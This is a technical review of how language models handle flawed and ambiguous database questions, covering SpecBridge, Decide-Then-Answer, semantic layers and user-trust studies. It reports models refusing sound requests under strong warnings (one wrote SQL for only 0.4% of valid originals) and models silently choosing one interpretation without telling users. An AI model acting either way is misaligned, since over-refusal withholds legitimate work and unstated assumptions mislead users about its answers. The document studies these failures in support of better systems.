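|---|---|---|---|
| Write SQL | 31.9% | 98.8% | not asked |
| The question may contain errors | 67.2% | 90.3% | 82.6% |
| The question contains a flaw | 93.1% | 52.3% | 32.1% |

With the ordinary instruction, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, detected only 49.2% of the flaws. A stronger warning raised detection, but mostly by making models more likely to reject any input, flawed or sound. Under the strongest warning, one model detected 96.8% of the flaws but wrote SQL for only 0.4% of the sound originals.

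With the milder warning, models detected over 90% of contradictions but only 24% of ambiguous requests and 19% of requests with an unclear aim. In 73% of the failures that Lin and colleagues analysed, the model had added an assumption that the request did not support. A model wrote the flawed requests, though people reviewed most of them, so the rates may differ for users' own mistakes.

A validator can catch some false premises, such as a plan that names a missing "customer size" column. The system then usually asks the planner for a repair. If the planner replaces the missing column with revenue, the new plan passes and the error is no longer visible. *Reflective Reasoning for SQL Generation* (Mohr, Gandarela and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in a system that revises its queries repeatedly. An early round sometimes introduced a mistaken table, join or condition, and later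 rounds refined the mistake instead of removing it. The first three rounds raised accuracy overall, but on Spider two small models lost 5 to 8 points between the third and sixth rounds.

### Choices that models make without saying so

A request is open when its wording fits more than one computation. Xu and colleagues use the phrase "average rental price per day" for films. Suppose one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days. Averaging the daily prices gives ($3 + $1) / 2 = $2.00. Dividing the average price by the average duration gives $6 / 4 = $1.50. Both calculations are reasonable, and a model makes a silent choice when it picks one without telling the user.

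The choice of how to average affected a well-known finding in economics, that high public debt slows growth. The original study averaged growth within each country and then across countries, so a single year from New Zealand weighed as much as decades from another country. A later reanalysis counted each year equally and found that high-debt countries grew by 2.2% a year, not −0.1%. The weighting explains only part of the difference, because the reanalysis also corrected the data. As execution graphs, the two calculations could differ by a single node that averages within each country first, and a validator would accept both.

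Xu and colleagues developed SpecBridge, published in November 2026, to measure silent choices. Each test is a set of three requests that differ only in one choice. For the films, one request specifies the average of each film's daily price, another specifies the average price divided by the average duration, and the third leaves the choice open with "average rental price per day". If a model answers both specific requests correctly but gives only one answer to the open request, it could compute the other interpretation but did not report it.

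They built the sets on 12 existing databases, using kinds of choice that had caused models to fail BIRD and Spider questions. Software and two reviewing models checked the sets, and 307 passed. Two of the researchers then reviewed these without seeing any model's results, and kept those where a reasonable analyst could mean either interpretation. After they also removed kinds of choice that published reference queries almost always settle the same way, 204 sets remained:

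| Choice | Sets |
|---|---|
| Average over rows or over groups | 61 |
| Count rows or distinct things | 47 |
| Include or exclude the cutoff value | 42 |
| Keep or skip missing values | 29 |
| Return one tied row or all of them | 24 |
| Meaning of a negation | 1 |

The prompt asked each model to state any important assumption and to add SQL for other interpretations, but the models usually returned one answer. Among the sets where a model answered both specific requests correctly, Claude Sonnet 5.5 returned both interpretations of the open request in 58%, GPT-6 Sol in 48%, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 31% and GPT-6 Luna in 15%. Across all sets, the models mentioned that a choice existed in 38% to 70% of cases.

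Few of these omissions were due to lack of ability. In 72% to 94% of the sets where a model missed an interpretation, it computed that interpretation correctly when asked for it directly. The models also almost never described a choice as open when the request's wording had settled it. They did worst on sets about ties. Claude Sonnet 5.5 returned both interpretations in only one of 22 such sets, perhaps because the choice depends on a row limit in the SQL that isn't in the request.

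One model family wrote the requests, but the results changed little when a model from another family rewrote 60 of the open ones. On AMBROSIA, an older set of ambiguous questions, the models could compute 49% to 66% of the interpretations they missed, a smaller share. The tests also leave out the choice in the running example. Of 12,467 BIRD and Spider questions that do not specify whether to keep unmatched rows, all but five have reference queries that make the same choice. It is therefore unknown how often models would mention the choice about N2.

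A system that asks for a single plan may hide more choices than these tests did. SpecBridge let models give two alternative queries and an explanation, but many plan formats allow only one graph. In *PlanCompiler*'s format, a planner could mention a choice in the warnings field, which the software ignores. The graph does record the computation the planner chose, but a user can discover that there was a choice only by reading the parameters and thinking of the alternative.

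### What benchmarks count as wrong

Silent choices also affect the accuracy figures for text-to-SQL. BIRD gives each question one reference query, even when the wording allows two readings. Xu and colleagues found 156 BIRD questions, about one in ten of the set they examined, whose answer changes under another interpretation. One question asks how many accounts in North Bohemia have made a transaction with a certain bank. The reference query counts transactions and returns 2,260, but only 55 different accounts are involved.

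The researchers confirmed that both interpretations were valid for 79 questions. On these, the four models scored 25% when only the reference answer counted as correct, and 57% when an answer under either interpretation did. The questions were chosen because their answers depend on the interpretation, so accepting both would raise scores on BIRD as a whole much less. A low score on such questions may mean only that a model chose a different interpretation from the one behind the reference answer. Even a model that scores well might not tell a user that there was a choice.

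### When repetition looks like confirmation

When a number looks surprising, people often check it by asking again. Replaying a stored plan cannot provide that check, because it repeats the number even if it is wrong.

The cache that Kim and Ailamaki propose could also mislead people who compare answers. Two colleagues could separately ask about the top region, in slightly different words, and both get "North" from the same recorded edit. They might take the match as confirmation, although both answers came from one decision to drop N2.

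Asking a model afresh is a better check, but it also has limits. Venkat and Anjali had GPT-5.1 answer each BIRD and Spider question five times, and compared the first answer with the others. The table shows how often at least four of the five results matched, counting the first:

| | When the first answer was right | When the first answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| BIRD | 970 of 1,175 (83%) | 107 of 249 (43%) |
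| Spider | 849 of 910 (93%) | 40 of 73 (55%) |

Agreement is therefore evidence that an answer is right. On BIRD, there were 4.7 right answers for every wrong one overall, and 9.1 among the answers with strong agreement. But about half of the wrong answers were as repeatable as most of the right ones. A model judged which answers were right, and people checked only ten of its judgments, so these figures are approximate. Venkat and Anjali work for the company that develops the system, though many of their results are unfavourable to it.

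Repeated runs can agree on a wrong answer if the model misreads the question the same way each time. In one case from a government organisation, a user asked how much water had been used. The system read tables about storage and reported the weight of stored products that contain water. When it was given an expert-approved definition of usage, it used the records of what staff had taken out of storage instead. Without that definition, five runs could all have read the storage tables and given the same wrong answer.

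Having a model answer the same request several times rarely reveals an open choice either. Xu and colleagues had each model write SQL five times for each of 55 open requests. No model's five queries included both interpretations for more than 14 of the requests. When the prompt asked for assumptions and alternatives, a single response per request from Claude Sonnet 5.5 included both for 34.

### Do plans make people trust wrong answers?

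A tidy plan that has passed its checks might make a wrong answer look more reliable. The evidence so far is indirect. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with an assistant on six simulated everyday tasks, such as making payments and booking flights. The assistant wrote a step-by-step plan in ordinary language, then carried it out. Three of the six plans had flaws.

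In the study, people's trust in a plan matched its quality 75% to 97% of the time when the plan was good, depending on the task and on how far people could intervene. When the plan was flawed, the two matched only 3% to 27% of the time. We would expect roughly these results if most people trusted every plan.

Letting people edit the plans did not solve this. One flawed plan put two payments into a single step, so the assistant made only one of them. Nobody reached the right result on that task without editing, and 10% to 13% did with it. On the three tasks with good plans, editing made the plans slightly worse on average. Every participant saw a plan, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have trusted the assistant less without one.

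*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), another small study, comes closer to the question. Having the model refine its plan seemed to raise people's trust without making them better at judging whether the plan was right, though the paper calls its results preliminary. *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?* (2026) found that people gave the model's answers a median rating of 6 for trust and 5 for their own understanding of them. Participants were still somewhat critical, and some trusted the model more on simple queries or when it had information about their company's data.

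Explanations can also help people find errors. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) cites a 30-person study of SQLucid, a tool that explains each part of a query in ordinary words, highlights the matching data and lets the user edit the explanation. People completed 85% of their tasks correctly with SQLucid, compared with 56% and 67% with two other tools, and were more confident.

None of these studies showed people a typed graph with a notice that it had passed validation. An experiment could show people the same wrong answer alone, with its SQL, or with a validated graph, and compare how many accept it in each form. Until someone runs one, a system should describe a plan that passes validation as "well-formed" or "able to run", because users may take "valid" to mean that the answer is right.

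## Checking the interpretation itself

A validator cannot decide whether customer N2 belongs in North's average, because that depends on what the user meant. A system can instead compute results for more than one interpretation, list the assumptions behind a plan, use definitions that people approved earlier, or have a second model or a person review the plan. Most of these methods work only if a person or model notices the ambiguity, and current models often miss it.

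### Answering every interpretation

Xu and colleagues found that models can usually compute the interpretations they fail to mention. Their method, Decide-Then-Answer, therefore looks for open choices first and writes queries afterwards. The first phase runs before the user replies:

1. One model call lists the interpretations of the request and writes each one out as a complete request.
2. If the list has only one entry, a second call answers it. Otherwise each interpretation, up to a limit of four, gets its own call.
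3. Software runs the queries, drops any that fail and shows identical results only once. The user sees one answer, with the others as alternatives.

The second phase begins if the user picks an alternative. The system keeps the original request word for word and adds one clause, such as "Divide the average price by the average duration."

The researchers tested the first phase on 90 questions from AMBROSIA, the older set of ambiguous questions, and on 111 open requests from SpecBridge. The table shows how many of them received every interpretation:

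| Model | Method | AMBROSIA (of 90) | SpecBridge (of 111) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Single answer | 9 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | One call, several queries allowed | 26 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Decide-Then-Answer | 32 | 78 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Single answer | 8 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | One call, several queries allowed | 18 | 47 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Decide-Then-Answer | 37 | 62 |

The method scored 29 percentage points higher on AMBROSIA and 63 higher on SpecBridge than the single answer that commercial assistants give. The SpecBridge figure overstates the advantage, because one query almost never returns both interpretations. The gain over one call that allows several queries was 13 to 14 points. The method used about three calls per request and was no less precise on clear requests than a single answer. It missed at least one interpretation for about six in ten AMBROSIA questions.

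In simulated conversations, the method also needed fewer user turns than a system that stops to ask a clarifying question: 35 fewer per 100 requests on AMBROSIA and 41 fewer on SpecBridge. This was because the user often saw the intended answer straight away and didn't need to reply. But the simulated user always recognised the intended interpretation, and a real user might not.

For the second phase, Xu and colleagues compared ways of passing on the user's choice. Adding one clause to the request gave the right result for 80.7% of 363 interpretations. Having a model rewrite the request as a standalone question, as some existing tools do, scored 10.5 points lower. The rewrites usually kept the user's choice but lost something else, such as a formula or a join. A system with typed plans could similarly change only the parameter that the choice concerns.

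### Asking only when the results differ

*Probing Ambiguity* (Yin, Peng et al., 2026) describes a method called Adversarial Intent Resolution. One model call writes the most likely interpretation of the request. A second call receives it and must find a different one that the wording also supports. The search continues until it finds nothing new or has five interpretations. Software then runs a query for each interpretation and drops any whose result duplicates another's. If at least two results remain, the system asks the user to choose.

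One of their examples is the request "Show $150 wellness programs and day spas." If the price applies to both, the answer has two rows. If it applies only to the wellness programs, the answer has six. The system shows the user both results and asks which one they meant.

The method can find interpretations without showing the model any stored data. Used this way with Claude Sonnet 4.5, it scored 0.679 on AMBROSIA, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and extra interpretations. A model trained on AMBROSIA scored 0.618, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.548 when the prompt simply asked for several interpretations. When both the trained model and the method had access to the whole database, the trained model scored higher, at 0.786 compared with 0.729.

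These scores give partial credit. Without the stored data, the method returned exactly the right set of results for only 46% of the questions, many of which were clear. In one failure, a user asked what experience a job required. The table listed both minimum and preferred years, but the system used the minimum without asking. The method also took about 40 seconds per request. Yin and colleagues did not test whether people understand the questions it asks.

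The method does not count interpretations as ambiguous if they agree on today's data, so the system does not ask about them. That is reasonable for a question someone asks once, but not for a plan that an organisation will rerun every quarter. For example, if every active customer paid this quarter, the left and inner joins would agree, and the system would drop one of them. If an active customer paid nothing in a later quarter, the two joins would give different results, but the stored plan would still use whichever one the system had kept. Decide-Then-Answer has the same gap because it merges identical results.

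The gap is wider if software compares only the final answer. Suppose N1 had paid 160 and N2 nothing. North's average would be 80 with a left join and 160 with an inner join, but either way it would be higher than South's 75. A system that compared only the name of the top region would miss the difference. An execution graph lets software also compare the outputs of earlier nodes. A system could also keep both plans, run both whenever the data change, and ask the user the first time their results differ.

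Showing the results beside the question helps users see why the choice matters, but it also lets them choose the interpretation that gives the answer they want. Dutta and Moharir's Isolation Principle keeps the planner from doing this, but a manager who would like North to win could still do it. When a figure has to withstand an audit, the system can describe the interpretations in words and show the numbers after the user has chosen.

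### Several open choices at once

Listing complete interpretations becomes impractical when a request leaves several choices open, since three choices with two options each make eight interpretations. *ARCS* (Hu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a form that presents each choice separately. The user picks from a list or, for a vague phrase such as "high transaction amount", sets a value with a slider. The user can also reject a choice that the system should not have raised.

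With the older model o4-mini, this form led to the right answer in 42% of tasks, compared with 29% for a list of complete interpretations. Free conversation did about as well, at 44%, but took almost twice as much effort from a simulated user. People in a small study also reported less effort and frustration with the form, but the study did not measure how often they noticed a wrong interpretation.

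The researchers built their test from 101 questions about six existing databases, with every open choice marked by hand. The results for two models show where the difficulty lies:

| | GPT-5 | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Found every open choice and its interpretations | 59.2% | 40.8% |
| Found exactly these and nothing else | 0.0% | 9.3% |
| Wrote a correct query when given the right interpretation | 67.5% | 74.6% |
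| Gave the right answer after consulting the simulated user | 57.9% | 51.8% |

GPT-6 Sol wrote better queries but gave fewer right answers, because it overlooked more choices. GPT-5 overlooked fewer, but every list it produced contained errors or unnecessary entries. The three models that Hu and colleagues examined in detail were all poor at noticing choices about how to compute something, the kind that decides between North and South.

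Models can also ask poor questions. In *BIRD-INTERACT*, Huo, Xu and colleagues (2025) removed information from 600 database tasks, so a model had to get it by asking a simulated user a limited number of questions. GPT-5 completed 8.67% of the tasks when the conversation followed a fixed order, and 17.00% when it could decide when to ask and when to explore the database. Completing a task also required a correct follow-up query, so the low scores partly reflect SQL errors. But GPT-5 did significantly better when given the clarifications two other models had obtained, so its own questions were part of the problem. Telling a model when to ask may not be enough, since Teixeira's extra rules for clarification made decisions about asking worse. Both tests used models older than the best now available.

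Results with simulated users also depend on how researchers build the simulation. Huo and colleagues found that ordinary simulated users mishandled up to 67% of the questions they should have refused, for example by giving away part of the solution. Their own version, which first sorts each question into one of three permitted types, mishandled as few as 2.7%. Across seven models, success rates with this version correlated at 0.84 with success rates when human experts answered, compared with 0.61 for an ordinary simulation.

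### Listing assumptions before any code exists

*Articulating Assumptions in AI-Generated Scientific Analyses through Task Decomposition* (Hammad and Nojiri, 2026) describes a system for particle physics that splits an analysis into stages, each with its own model call. One stage looks for choices that the request leaves open. It receives an itemised request and a list of available functions, and returns up to three phrases from the request, each with a question, two interpretations and a recommended default. If a request requires "exactly one lepton", a class of particles that includes electrons and muons, the question might be whether the limit applies to electrons and muons together or to each separately.

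The model Qwen3-32B checked seven requests ten times each and raised 208 points:

| Kind of point | Number |
|---|---|
| A choice that was really open | 47 |
| A choice the request had already settled | 143 |
| A useful caution based on knowledge of physics | 11 |
| An alternative with no support in the request | 7 |

A physicist would therefore have answered about three unnecessary questions for every one about an open choice. Part of the problem was how the system ranked its points. One request excluded events that contained a certain kind of jet (a spray of particles) without specifying whether this meant all jets or only those that had passed an earlier filter. When the system could list any number of points, it raised this ambiguity in nine of ten runs, compared with one of ten when it had to choose the three most important.

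Another request asked for a plot of the top quark's mass between 100 and 250 GeV (a unit of particle mass), but didn't say whether to discard events outside that range. In nine of ten runs, the generated program discarded them, leaving 1,205 events. The remaining program kept them, leaving 1,777. Hammad and Nojiri then rewrote the request to make the range explicitly a filter. The mismatch disappeared because the request now asked for what most of the programs had already been doing. For a physicist who wanted only a plot, the request should instead have said to keep the events outside the range.

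### Meanings and methods approved in advance

An organisation can settle some choices in advance by defining its terms in a semantic layer. MIT Sloan's *Why a semantic layer is pivotal to your AI strategy*, a summary of a 2026 research briefing, explains that different systems in one company may label the same customers differently and apply different rules to them. The article reports no measurements, and most published comparisons come from companies that sell semantic layers.

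A layer can define revenue as payments minus refunds, and an active customer as one with an open account. If it also contains "revenue per active customer" and "revenue per paying customer", the model still has to select the one the user wants. The layer lets the name of the chosen metric appear beside the answer, which makes a mistake easier to see, but only for users who know that the other metric exists.

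An ontology of a field's concepts can also help a model interpret results. *Domain-Grounded Tool Orchestration for LLM-Guided Scientific Analysis* (Lee, Jourdain and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an ontology for airflow, in which each entry links a phenomenon to the measurements that reveal it and the tools that compute them. GPT-4o-mini chose the same tools with and without the ontology, apparently because the tool descriptions were already clear enough.

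The ontology did change how well the model understood the results. On 34 questions, its accuracy depended on how it received the information:

| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No ontology | 0.41 |
| The whole ontology | 0.56 |
| The relevant entry within a tool's output | 0.74 |
| Only the relevant fact | 0.91 |

Without help, for example, the model called two other kinds of airflow turbulent because it had misunderstood the number that distinguishes them. Some of the supplied facts nearly gave the answer, and the test used one small, old model, so the gain may differ in size for current models. The test suggests that a large store of definitions has limited use unless software can find the right one. It gives no evidence that an ontology prevents a model from choosing the wrong analysis, a risk that Lee and colleagues themselves describe as "mitigated rather than eliminated".

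*From Question to Evidence* (2026) goes further and proposes approving whole methods. In its system, a model only works out what the user is asking. Fixed rules then select a program that people wrote and reviewed beforehand, and the program returns the result and the evidence for it. The paper argues that when an organisation already has an accepted way to compute a figure, having a model devise a new one for each request adds a source of error and no benefit. It also proves that a small set of operations can express every analysis in a defined class, but an organisation's catalogue of approved programs may still lack the one a user needs.

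In the paper's test, three small models planned the analysis themselves in 330 runs. None of their procedures gave both the right answer and the required evidence on all five versions of the data. All 110 runs with approved programs did. The comparison favours the approved programs because they already contained the right method, while the models planning for themselves had to discover it and also supply evidence in the required form. Much stronger models now exist. The result supports reusing a method once people have approved it, but is weak evidence about how well models recognise what a user wants when the wording is unclear.

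In the running example, an approved program would treat N2 the same way for every user, so the catalogue would need a second program for users who meant only paying customers.

### Review by a second model or a person

Hammad and Nojiri also had a model review the finished programs. One call described what each program computed, and another compared this description and the code with the request. The model that had written the programs, Qwen3-14B, did both jobs. How many errors it caught depended heavily on the type:

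| Error in the program | Programs with the error | Errors the reviewer reported |
|---|---|---|
| Measured an angle between the wrong objects | 10 | 10 |
| Used the wrong angular limit for muons | 10 | 9 |
| Used the jet with the most momentum instead of the closest one | 8 | 1 |
| Treated the range of a plot as a filter | 9 | 0 |

The reviewer reported the wrong jet in only one of the eight programs, although the description showed the error in all of them. It also missed the plot-range error, but there the description never showed the extra filter. These results are consistent with the reviewer sharing the misreading of the model that wrote the program. A larger model from the same family made the plot mistake in all ten of its own programs, so it might have been no better as a reviewer. But Hammad and Nojiri did not try a reviewer from another family on these programs, so other explanations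 remain possible.

A model from another family may detect different problems. When Xu and colleagues had two models classify the causes of failed benchmark questions, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol agreed on only 53% of them. GPT-6 Sol attributed the failure to an open choice in 35 cases, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 16. A disagreement can direct a person to a doubtful case, but it does not show which model is right.

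Models can also flag ambiguity where people find none. Of the 307 SpecBridge sets that had passed software checks and review by two models, the researchers rejected 75. In most of these, the wording favoured one interpretation or a common convention settled the matter. These rejections and the 143 unnecessary points in the physics study suggest that a system should let users dismiss a question quickly, as Hu and colleagues' form does.

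People who know both the data and SQL can make these judgments, but their time is expensive. Hu and colleagues spent an average of 2.5 hours per question finding every open choice and writing a query for every combination of interpretations. Checking one plan should take much less time, but looking for everything it leaves out is still slow.

Ordinary users may miss errors in a plan even when they can read it. In the study of everyday tasks, most people trusted flawed plans. That study and the SQLucid study measured trust and completed tasks, but not how often a reviewer spots a wrong join in SQL, in an explanation or in a graph. Without that evidence, asking a user one specific question is safer than showing them seven nodes and relying on them to find the problem.

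### The question that separates North from South

In the running example, the question could be "Should active customers who paid nothing last quarter count towards their region's average?" If the user says yes, the plan needs a left join and the result is South. If the user says no, it needs an inner join and the result is North. The question does not mention joins, so someone who has never used a database can answer it.

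With a typed plan, the system can present this question without relying on the model. Two values of the "how" parameter fit here, so software could run the plan once with each and compare the results. The registry's designer would write the question for that parameter in advance.

This would not lead to a question about every parameter. Xu and colleagues tested 664 BIRD questions with an open choice, and the other interpretation changed the answer for only the 156 mentioned earlier, or 23%. A system that asked only in such cases would ask nothing in the other three-quarters, but it would also miss choices that matter only once the data change.

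Changing parameters cannot find every misreading. If the planner had compared total revenue instead of average revenue, the error would be in the choice of operation. If it had written the whole computation in one SQL field, there would be no "how" parameter to change. Some questions would also be unnecessary because the request already answers them. The system could first have a model check the request's wording, as Decide-Then-Answer does, but that check may be wrong.

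If the user answers yes, the system keeps the request and adds the clause "Count active customers with no revenue as zero." It also stores the question, the answer and the time of the answer in the trace, so an auditor can see that a person made this choice and whether they had already seen the result.

The answer also lets the validator reject an inner join at that point in the plan. After the run, the executor can add up the numbers of customers behind the two averages and check that the total matches the four active customers. If the query had counted customer numbers from the revenue table, the total would be three, and the system could stop before it reported North.
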